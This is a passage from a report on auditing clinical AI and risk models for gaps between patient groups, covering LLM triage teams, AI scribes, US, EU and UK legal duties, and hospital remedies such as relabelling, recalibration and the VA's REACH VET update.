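| Team | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Pairs (approx.) | Gap in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, every copy reads all others | 35 | 10 | 360 | 0.069 |
| Llama, chain | 22 | 0 | 360 | 0.061 |
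| Mistral, neighbours only | 20 | 13 | 360 | 0.019 |

The average gap was 0.044 triage levels. If the levels had a standard deviation of 0.7, a comparison of separate patients would need about 4,000 patients in each group to detect a gap that small. A counterfactual test needs far fewer cases because both versions of each case describe the same patient.

Several common checks would have missed the gap:

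- **Reading the decisions for one version.** One patient had a fever two days after a procedure and a history of cardiac arrest. All five copies put the White version at level 3. Three put the Black version at the more urgent level 2, and after one round of discussion the other two joined them. Either record, read alone, shows a team agreeing on a plausible answer.
- **Comparing accuracy by race.** For the 60 cases with a recorded triage level to compare against, each team's average error differed by at most 0.044 levels between the Black and White versions. Moving a patient up a level corrects some decisions and spoils others, so the average error hardly changes.
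- **Reading the stated reasons.** In a rerun where two of the models explained themselves, none of the 1,983 explanations behind the differing decisions mentioned race.

Counterfactual tests of the individual models revealed the racial gap. Before any discussion between models, the triage level differed in 6% to 11% of pairs, and in most of those the model rated the Black version as more urgent. Such tests cannot measure the gap after discussion. For Qwen3 in a chain, the gap grew from 0.033 to 0.064 triage levels.

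Wang and colleagues conclude that every model has at least one arrangement that amplifies its gap, but their data support this only weakly. Mistral's gap in the first answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four arrangements. This must be chance variation, because the copies had not yet communicated and so the arrangement could not have affected their answers. Averaged over all 20 teams, the gap was 0.044 both before and after discussion. If discussion were equally likely to widen or narrow each gap, all five models would have at least one widening arrangement about 72% of the time. The evidence that discussion fails to remove the gap is much stronger. Of the 60 runs, 57 ended with the Black version more urgent, three ended with no difference, and none ended with the Black version less urgent.

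In the preprint, a sex difference appeared only when copies of Qwen3 worked as a team. The copies recommended imaging equally for men and women when they answered separately. When they communicated through a central copy, the imaging gap changed in ten encounters during the first round, each time towards more imaging for men. The team's final decisions showed no sex disparity, so this exploratory result is not evidence of unequal care, but it is a reason to test the whole system rather than assume that the results for its parts apply.

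Telling the final step to ignore race, or removing race from the text it received, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 levels, because the copies' earlier decisions already reflected the label. Telling every copy to set stereotypes aside widened the gap in 17 of 20 teams. But in Omar and colleagues' study, prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. A hospital that adds a fairness instruction should therefore rerun the test.

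### Which version was right

Changing only the patient's stated race does not change how urgently the patient needs care. If the two versions get different triage levels, at least one is wrong, unless the case is so borderline that either level would do. The direction of the difference does not show which level is wrong. If level 2 was correct, the model would leave the White patient waiting too long. If level 3 was correct, it would move the Black patient ahead of sicker people and perhaps cause unnecessary tests.

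The recorded triage levels don't clearly show which version the models got wrong more often. All five models underrated urgency relative to the record more often than they overrated it, and four had slightly lower average error on the Black version. This hints that they were wrong more often on the White version, but the differences are tiny and rest on 60 cases. All five models also rated more Black versions than White ones above the recorded urgency. The record is also a weak standard. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, caution that such levels are nurses' first judgements and prone to mistakes.

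A better check is to give several clinicians the cases in which the model's decision changed, with race removed, and ask how urgent each one is. If the decision for the version that mentions no race matches the one for the White version, the word "Black" changed the decision, but the decision for the Black version could still be the better one. Wang and colleagues consider the disparity harmful in either direction because it makes care depend on identity instead of need. This argument is strong for race in their triage cases, but equal answers are not always the goal. Sex, for example, can change which diagnoses are likely, so they limited their test of sex to encounters where it should make no difference.

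### Ambient scribes in use

Few published audits of AI scribes used in clinics compare patient groups. *Beyond Time Saved* reviewed six real-world evaluations, and none reported performance by patients' language or demographic characteristics. One of the six covered about 2.5 million encounters at Permanente, a large US medical group, so it had enough patients to compare groups. A single reviewer chose the six studies, and hospitals may have unpublished results.

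The available findings are fragments:

- **Age.** *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a comparison of AI and human scribes across 710 emergency encounters. Note quality was comparable for adults, but the AI's notes were worse for children.
- **Language.** Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observed 535 consultations with 12 Dutch GPs and trainees. In interviews, GPs reported that summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages. The study did not measure how much worse.

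An audit of an AI scribe may have too few notes to compare patient groups. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* scored only 18 pairs of notes. The notes may also not represent all patients, because clinicians choose when to turn a scribe on. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, clinicians used the scribe in 18.2% of 10,344 encounters, and those patients were younger than the rest. If clinicians switch the scribe off when a visit needs an interpreter, an audit of its notes will include few of the visits where errors are most likely. The audit should therefore also report how often clinicians used the scribe for each group.

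Simulated visits avoid the selection problem. Rabotin and colleagues staged five visits in which a Spanish-speaking patient or caregiver and an English-speaking clinician talked through an interpreter, who made 20 scripted errors. They played the recordings to two commercial scribes:

| Interpreter's errors in | Scribe A repeated | Scribe B repeated |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's words | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
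| The clinician's words | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Both | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

In one visit, the patient mentioned poor hearing and the interpreter left it out. Scribe A's note included the phrase "no other hearing problems".

These figures do not show that scribes make notes worse, because a clinician who speaks no Spanish would have heard only the interpreter and would probably have written down most of the same errors in the patient's words. Scribe A sometimes did better, recovering a mention of a child's wheezing from the original Spanish. A correct note can also hide an interpreting error, as when Scribe B recorded advice to use a steroid cream for no more than ten days but the interpreter had never passed that limit on.

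AI scribes have had limited testing on accented speech. HealthDay (2026) reports a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes on five standardised visits. The AI notes scored lower than the human notes on all five. In the two visits with accented speech, the gap was about three points and not statistically significant, compared with about seven points in a visit where both speakers wore masks. Each visit had a different script, so the study cannot separate the effect of an accent from that of the case.

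*Beyond Time Saved* sets out what a fuller audit would report for each patient group: transcription and content errors, time saved, how much clinicians had to correct, and patients' experience, all with sample sizes and confidence intervals. It recommends comparing AI notes both with transcripts and with notes the same clinicians wrote before they had the scribe. The older notes matter because clinicians already describe some groups in more stigmatising terms, and a scribe could reduce or increase that disparity.

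### Drafted replies to patients

No published audit appears to have compared AI-drafted replies between patient groups. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI drafts, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent.

Even without AI, some groups of patients were less likely to get a prompt reply to their messages. Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, studied 341,836 patients who had written to their primary care doctor. Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than White patients to get a reply within one business day, and patients who preferred Spanish were less likely to get one than those who preferred English. A hospital should record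 these differences before it introduces AI-drafted replies, or it could blame the software for an old gap or fail to notice that the gap has grown.

The hospital can then compare how often each group's messages receive a draft, how often clinicians use it, how much they change it and how long the patient waits. Heavy editing of replies to Spanish-speaking patients might mean that the drafts are poor, but light editing might only mean that clinicians cannot read Spanish well enough to correct them. Bilingual reviewers can distinguish these cases by scoring a sample of both the drafts and the sent replies.

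## Legal duties and hospital practice

No US federal rule requires a hospital to measure a model's performance separately for each patient group. Hospitals must avoid discriminating through the tools they use, and they largely decide for themselves how to check. The main rules stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Rule | What it asks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Section 1557 rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | Hospitals make reasonable efforts to find tools that use protected attributes and to reduce the risk of discrimination | In force |
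| US health IT certification, source attributes | Software developers show users how they built and tested predictive tools | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| US Title VI disparate-impact regulations | Hospitals avoid methods that have discriminatory effects by race, colour or national origin | Removed in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Developers examine their data for bias | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

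### The US nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. The 2024 rule that implements it applies to any provider that receives Medicare payments, according to DLA Piper (2024). The rule's section on "patient care decision support tools" covers paper flowcharts as well as software.

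HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to health care organisations, explains what the section requires:

- **No discrimination.** Since July 2024, a hospital must not discriminate through its use of a tool.
- **Identification.** Since May 2025, it must make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure a protected attribute.
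- **Mitigation.** For each tool it finds, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

What counts as reasonable depends on the hospital. The office expects more from a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than from a small provider. It also considers whether the hospital changed the tool, what the vendor disclosed, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools. Auditing real-world performance is one of the letter's suggestions for mitigation, along with staff training, written policies and human review. A hospital could therefore comply without calculating sensitivity by group.

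The identification duty depends on a model's inputs, which do not reliably predict its performance gaps. A sepsis model that uses age is clearly covered. A chest X-ray classifier that receives only an image seems not to be, although models can detect race from X-rays. But the letter also gives the pulse oximeter, which has no input for race, as an example of a tool that may need mitigation. The safest reading for a hospital is that it must act on a known performance gap whatever the tool's inputs are.

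In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but section 92.210 is not among the parts listed in the Federal Register notice (2026). Enforcement is less certain. The letter dates from the last days of the previous administration, and the American College of Radiology reported in 2025 that changed priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions less clear.

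### Gaps that nobody intended

Most performance gaps are unintentional, so it matters whether the law covers discriminatory effects or only intent. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for unintended effects under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. The department will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional.

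LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that removing these provisions changes only Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital accused of discrimination over an unintended racial gap now has a stronger defence. It is unclear whether courts would accept that defence.

The change could also discourage audits, because a hospital that measures a racial gap creates a record that investigators might use. Not measuring is also risky, since the civil rights office asks whether a hospital had notice of a problem and a process for finding one. A hospital is probably in the best position if it audits, records its findings and acts on them.

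The July rule also deleted a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race in order to reach groups they had served poorly. A hospital that wants to set a different alert threshold for one racial group should therefore take legal advice first.

States can go further than the federal government. In 2022, California's attorney general wrote to 30 hospital chief executives to ask which decision tools they used and how they checked those tools for racial bias. In January 2025, the same office advised health care companies that California's civil rights law covers discriminatory effects as well as intent. That law does not depend on the federal Title VI regulations.

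### The end of the federal model label

Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to show users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's funding, intended use, training data, validation and known limits, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software.

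Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that the requirement did not cover another company's model that a hospital had chosen, even if the record system delivered the model's results to clinicians.

The federal health IT office, ONC, has issued a final rule, HTI-5, that ends the requirement for model labels and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes, but the final rule removes 14 and revises seven. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026. Hospitals that want the current labels should save copies before then.

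ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms belongs under FDA oversight and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the labels are read by the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not by bedside clinicians.

The objection is persuasive because HTI-5 relies on the nondiscrimination rule as a safeguard while removing a standard source of the information the rule calls for. The civil rights office suggests that hospitals comply with the rule by asking vendors which inputs their tools use.

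### What device makers disclose

The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device, but many of the decision-support tools in health records fall outside its review, as Nonalgorithmic points out. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that developers of the AI devices it does review report performance by subgroup, including sex, age, race and ethnicity, but FDA guidance does not bind developers.

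Public summaries of FDA-approved AI medical devices have disclosed little about the patients studied. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the summaries of 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not report age. The FDA may have seen more data, but a hospital choosing between products usually has only the summary and whatever the vendor agrees to share.

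### Europe and the limits of privacy law

To check for discrimination, an auditor needs data on the patient attributes that privacy law protects most strictly. US hospitals face relatively few legal obstacles, because the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, lets them use their own records for quality assessment without asking each patient for permission. Their main difficulty is missing or incorrect data on these attributes.

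The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organisations may process only on specific grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European hospital can usually compare patients by sex or age more easily than by ethnic origin.

As passed in 2024, the AI Act also let developers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They could do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. They had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

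These safeguards protect patients but complicate repeated audits. A developer that deletes ethnicity data after one audit has to collect it again for the next. The ban on sharing also makes it harder for a trusted third party to link the records. Keeping the group totals from each audit would allow comparisons over time without keeping anyone's ethnicity on file, as long as the totals are large enough not to identify people.

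The original permission did not cover hospitals that only use a system. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the amending law in force since 27 July 2026, extended the permission to such users and to systems outside the high-risk class. During the negotiations, the EU's data protection authorities pressed lawmakers to keep strict necessity as the test. A hospital that can show strict necessity and meets the original safeguards has the strongest case for using the data.

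The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including the triage of emergency patients, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until these duties apply, European hospitals have to rely mainly on existing medical device, equality and data protection law.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their products since June 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, which has an equality monitoring condition that allows an organisation to use data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation to check that it treats people equally, but not to make decisions about a particular person.

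British public bodies, including NHS hospitals, must also consider how their actions affect equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. An NHS hospital would have difficulty using a vendor's refusal to share data to defend its own failure to check a model for bias.

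### How many hospitals check

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 national survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system.

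The federal health IT office's analysis of the 2024 survey found higher shares, about 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports. A hospital could say it had evaluated for bias whether it compared sensitivity across ten groups or checked a single model by sex, so the figures probably overstate how many run anything like a full subgroup audit.

Published research is also patchy. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None used a formal fairness metric such as equalized odds, though the review found that comparisons of performance across groups, such as AUROC by sex or race, were "somewhat common".

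Rountree and colleagues blame a lack of diverse data and of clear advice about which metrics to use. Of the 14 cardiovascular papers that had data on race or ethnicity, 13 drew more than half their participants from a single group. The search dates from November 2023 and covered papers about models, not hospitals' internal audits, so it is weak evidence about current hospital practice.

### Testing a model without the vendor's figures

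A hospital can learn a good deal about a purchased model even if the vendor publishes no subgroup results. Epic's Deterioration Index, which hundreds of hospitals have adopted, scores the risk that an inpatient will need intensive care or die. Epic did not report the model's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex, or publish detailed demographics for its training data. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues tested it at eight hospitals in the University of Minnesota's health system, three of them rural, in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (2023).

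The health system ran the model silently, so no clinician acted on the scores. The researchers analysed 13,918 hospital stays from early 2021. In 1,436 of them the patient deteriorated, which they defined as going on a ventilator, moving to intensive care or dying. AUROC was 0.69 with one score per stay and 0.76 with every score counted separately. Epic had reported 0.80 by the first method and later 0.71 by the second.

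For each group, Byrd and colleagues divided the model's sensitivity by its sensitivity in a reference group, using a single threshold:

| Group | Reference group | Stays with deterioration | Sensitivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | White | 33 | 0.64 |
| Black | White | 104 | 1.21 |
| Ethnicity not disclosed | Known ethnicity, not Hispanic | 108 | 0.76 |
| Under 60 | 60 or older | Not reported | 0.56 |

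The result for American Indian and Alaska Native patients received the most attention, but it is based on only 33 cases. If the model flagged 30% of White patients who deteriorated, a ratio of 0.64 would mean it flagged about 6 of the 33. The exact 95% interval for 6 of 33 runs from about 7% to 35%, so the true sensitivity could have been the same for both groups. The researchers ran no significance tests and call the group differences exploratory. They also suggest that their hospitals may send White patients to intensive care sooner than equally ill American Indian patients, which would distort the outcome label.

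The age gap deserves at least as much attention. The model was little more than half as sensitive in patients under 60 as in older patients, but its PPV was 1.56 times as high in the younger group. This suggests that younger patients had to be in more obvious danger before they reached the threshold, much as in the Boston sepsis data.

A summary score used in the study would hide this problem. It adds the ratios for AUROC, sensitivity and PPV, so a reference group scores 3. Patients under 60 score more than 3.12 because their high PPV outweighs the low sensitivity. The model therefore appears to serve younger patients better, even though it misses a far larger share of those who deteriorate.

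Without the vendor's help, the researchers could find performance gaps but not fully explain them. They could not check whether the training data had too few young or American Indian patients. They tried to combine attributes such as age, race and sex, but many of the resulting groups had few patients or none.

### Contracts and small hospitals

Now that the federal label is gone, a hospital's best chance to get information is before it signs the contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 source attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers sample contract clauses and a pre-purchase checklist.

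For a subgroup audit, these terms would help most:

- The vendor provides performance by group, with the number of events in each.
- The hospital can export every score, including those below the threshold, together with the model version.
- The vendor gives notice before it changes the model.
- The hospital may share its results with other hospitals and publish them.

Hospitals can easily overlook the right to publish audit results. The Minnesota paper reported Epic's own AUROC for the Deterioration Index with the company's permission. If a contract bars publication, every hospital that buys the model has to find the same performance gap itself.

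A large health system can negotiate such terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract and may have nobody to do the analysis. The Stanford audit took an average of 115 hours per setting at a university hospital with its own data scientists.

More staff would not solve the whole problem, because a hospital with 2,000 admissions a year might see only about three cases a year in a small patient group.

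Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor or uninsured patients. A sensible arrangement would be for the small hospital to record scores, outcomes and patient attributes correctly, and for a larger partner, a regional network or the vendor to pool the results. The vendor could assemble the most cases because only it has a relationship with every hospital that uses the model. But it has a commercial interest in the results, so someone independent should check the analysis.

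## What changed after an audit

An audit helps patients only if someone acts on it, and few published audits record what the hospital or developer did next. Sorted by remedy, the best-documented cases look like this:

| Remedy | Model | Documented response | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| New label | Algorithm that picks patients for extra care | Developer tested a new label with the auditors | No published measurement |
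| Recalibration | Malnutrition model at Mount Sinai, New York | Researchers tested a correction on later patients | None reported |
| New inputs | Veterans Affairs suicide risk model | New version in use since June 2025 | Measured only for the old version |
| Restricted use | Suicide models built for research | Researchers advised health systems to pause | None, as no clinic used them |
| Review of the formula | UK liver transplant score | Formal review under way in 2025 | Not yet known |
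| New threshold, or withdrawal | No well-documented case | | |

### A new label for patients' needs

The best-known subgroup audit concerned software that selects patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies the software as Optum's Impact Pro. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, outside researchers Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The health system automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

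The researchers compared the health of patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

The cause was the label, because the developer had trained the model to predict health care costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending on Black patients was about $1,800 a year lower than on white patients. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who used the developer's label would have found nothing wrong.

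The study's most quoted figure, an increase in the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly replaced the healthiest White patient above that line with the sickest Black patient below it, until the two were equally sick. The increase measures the size of the problem, but no real model could achieve it, because the simulation used each patient's actual health in the year the model was predicting.

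The researchers also trained three models of their own, which differed only in the label. The results for the top 3% of patients are a better guide to what a new label can do:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
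| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, and the selected patients had more illness. They accounted for less of the spending, which may matter to an insurer that runs the programme to save money.

The developer then repeated the audit on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the developer kept the same patients, inputs and training method, but changed the label to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This drop is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap.

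The effect in hospitals is much less clear. The researchers planned to help the developer build the change into a future version, but no published study appears to compare which patients the old and new versions selected in practice, or how those patients' health changed. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight large US health insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment on the findings. In a 2023 Commonwealth Fund interview, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer said that many algorithms used for this purpose still had the bias.

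The same research group went on to work with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) reports that using the wrong label was a far more common problem in these projects than predicting the right label poorly for some groups. The group was known for finding label problems, so organisations with such problems may have been more likely to approach it. The playbook advises retraining the model on a better label, collecting new data if no suitable label exists, and suspending the model if neither works.

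### Recalibration at Mount Sinai

Five hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system have used a model called MUST-Plus since 2020 to find malnourished inpatients. Dietitians use its daily scores to decide whom to see first. Liou, Scott and colleagues, most of whom worked at Mount Sinai, compared the scores with the dietitians' diagnoses (*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, 2024). They used data from 49,652 patients from 2021 and 2022 to work out a correction, and tested it on 17,278 patients from the first nine months of 2023.

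The model exaggerated the risk for everyone, and more for women than for men. The researchers report calibration intercepts, where 0 is ideal and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk. An intercept is easier to read as the actual risk of patients whom the model scores at 50%, which follows from the formula 1 / (1 + e^−intercept):

| Group | Intercept before | Actual risk at a score of 50% | Intercept after | Actual risk at a score of 50% |
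|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −1.17 | 24% | −0.15 | 46% |
| Black | −1.07 | 26% | 0.00 | 50% |
| Men | −0.88 | 29% | 0.00 | 50% |
| Women | −1.49 | 18% | −0.11 | 47% |

The difference between Black and White patients was statistically significant but was about two percentage points at this score. The difference between men and women was about 11 points and deserved more attention.

The correction, called logistic recalibration, shifts and stretches the scores to fit the observed rates. It brought predicted risks close to the real ones in every group, but overall sensitivity fell from 75% to 35%. In the 2023 data, about 232 of every 1,000 patients were malnourished. The original model would have missed 58 of them and the recalibrated model 151, but recalibration would have reduced false alarms from about 200 to 54.

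Sensitivity fell because recalibration lowered the scores and the thresholds did not change. Each hospital flags patients who score above a set threshold, which ranges from 44% to 58% across sites. Recalibration turns a score of 50% into roughly 24%, so a hospital that kept its old threshold would flag far fewer patients. Liou and colleagues expect lower thresholds to restore sensitivity, but leave this for future work.

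However, lower thresholds would not resolve the difference between women and men. Correcting the gap in calibration had reversed the gap in sensitivity. The model had been more sensitive in women than in men, but after the correction its sensitivity was 27% in women, which implies about 41% in men.

How much a new threshold could help depends on how the hospital applies the correction. If it applies one correction to everyone and lowers the threshold to match, it will flag the same patients as before, because their ranking has not changed. But a single correction would barely reduce the difference between men's and women's intercepts. The near-equal intercepts after recalibration suggest that the researchers fitted a separate correction for each sex. With separate corrections and a shared threshold of 24%, a woman would be flagged at about 56% on the original scale and a man at about 45%.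 That is reasonable if the hospital wants a flag to mean the same risk in both sexes, but the hospital would find a smaller share of malnourished women than it does now.

The audit probably also overstates the original model's sensitivity. It included only patients whom a dietitian had evaluated, and the dietitians had used the model's scores to choose them. Malnourished patients with low scores were therefore less likely to be included.

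Liou and colleagues conclude from past records that recalibration was effective. They do not report that Mount Sinai used the corrected scores, or that patients ate better, recovered faster or saw a dietitian sooner. Because sensitivity fell, a hospital would have had good reason not to adopt the correction without new thresholds.

### New inputs for the veterans' suicide model

The clearest case of a changed model in use comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Since 2017, its REACH VET programme has scanned records each month to identify the patients in the top 0.1% of predicted suicide risk at each facility, about 6,700 people nationally. A coordinator alerts each patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and contacts them.

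Criticism came from outside the department. Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) reports that the charity Disabled American Veterans objected in March 2024 that the model ignored military sexual trauma. The Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, followed with an investigation in May. The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024) reports that the model used 61 variables, including one that raised a veteran's priority for being a divorced or widowed man, but no comparable variable did so for women. The model also left out intimate partner violence. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell their VA clinician that they have experienced military sexual trauma.

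Neither the charity nor the journalists measured a performance gap. The VA declined to give the Fuller Project data on the veterans the model had flagged, so the journalists could inspect only the inputs. Male veterans have a higher suicide rate than female veterans, and an accurate model should reflect that, so extra weight for men is not in itself a fault. To show that the model performed worse for women, an auditor would have had to compare its sensitivity or calibration in women and men.

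The missing variables are a better reason for concern. The VA's head of suicide prevention told the Fuller Project that the department had considered military sexual trauma but left it out because it was not among the strongest predictors. The developers had used a statistical method that keeps a variable only if it improves prediction enough across all patients. Most VA patients are men, so a variable can be important for finding women at risk and still add little to overall accuracy. Testing the variable separately among women would have revealed this.

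The VA disputed that its model favoured men. In October 2024 it said it had tested the existing model for fairness across demographic groups and was still testing candidate replacements. But by then it was also adding variables specific to women. REACH VET 2.0 came into use in June 2025, according to VA researcher McCarthy's slides in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity.

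The criticism seems to have influenced the new inputs, since it came first and the inputs closely match what the critics asked for. It is less clear whether the VA would have replaced the model anyway. The old model dated from 2017, and one official told Congress that the purpose of the change was to keep the model's performance high. A Senate bill introduced in September 2024 would also have required the two new inputs.

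*Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the paper on the new model, describes 650 predictors and data on more than seven million veterans. It reports "equitable performance across demographic groups" but gives no figures for any group. Those figures matter because the VA removed race and added women's risk factors in the same update, and removing race can make risk estimates less accurate for some groups, as it did with the UK Biobank diabetes model.

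### Whether the veterans' programme saved lives

Studies of patient outcomes cover only the original version of the programme. By September 2021, clinicians were reviewing the care of 99% of flagged veterans, up from 46% in March 2017. The VA's own evaluation, which McCarthy summarises, found that flagged veterans kept more appointments and had fewer recorded suicide attempts, but found no significant association with deaths.

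A later study, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, compared deaths before and after the programme began, using 266,246 observations. The hazard ratio for suicide, where a value below 1 means fewer deaths, was 1.18 after six months (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.69) and 0.92 after two years (0.68 to 1.24). The six-month result is consistent with anything from a 17% reduction in the suicide hazard to a 69% increase.

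The study provided very little evidence about women, who made up under 8% of the observations. If women died by suicide at the same rate as men, they accounted for only about 44 of the 566 suicides within six months. Even though the VA is the largest integrated health system in the United States, it will need several years of data to learn whether version 2.0 prevents suicides among women. It could find out much sooner whether the new version flags more of the women who later attempt suicide.

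Another audit of the original model has had no documented effect. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* examined patients involved with the criminal legal system, who have one of the highest suicide rates among VA patients:

| | All VA patients | Legal-involved patients |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides the model missed | 98.1% | 82.4% |
| Flagged patients who died by suicide | 0.05% | 0.10% |

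The model performed better for the legal-involved group on both measures, but it still missed more than four in five of the group's suicides. An auditor who looked only for a disadvantage would have stopped before finding this. Most of the misses follow from the programme's design, because a list limited to 0.1% of patients cannot include most people at risk. In Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), Ronald Kessler, who helped refine the model, estimates that the top 0.1% account for 2% to 3% of suicides among VA patients. He argues that applying a different model to recently hospitalised veterans would reach three times as many people who die by suicide for the same effort.

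Researchers then retrained the model on legal-involved patients alone (*Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*). PPV rose by 0.7 percentage points, and the share of missed cases fell by almost two points. The high-risk list includes an average of 672 legal-involved patients, so the gain in PPV means about five more are correctly identified each month. The retrained model was better at predicting suicide attempts but not deaths. The VA does not appear to have announced a separate model for this group.

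### Models that researchers advised against using

*Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide*, by Yates Coley and colleagues, is sometimes treated as a case in which an audit stopped a model. The researchers built two models to predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit, using almost 14 million visits to seven US health systems. They trained the models on half the patients and tested them on the rest. The results below are for the simpler model, with a threshold that flags the riskiest 10% of visits:

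| Group | Suicides per 10,000 visits | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.65 | 0.83 | 62% |
| Black | 0.56 | 0.78 | 10% |
| Race or ethnicity not recorded | 5.71 | 0.64 | 28% |

("Suicides" here means visits followed by a suicide, so one death can count several times.)

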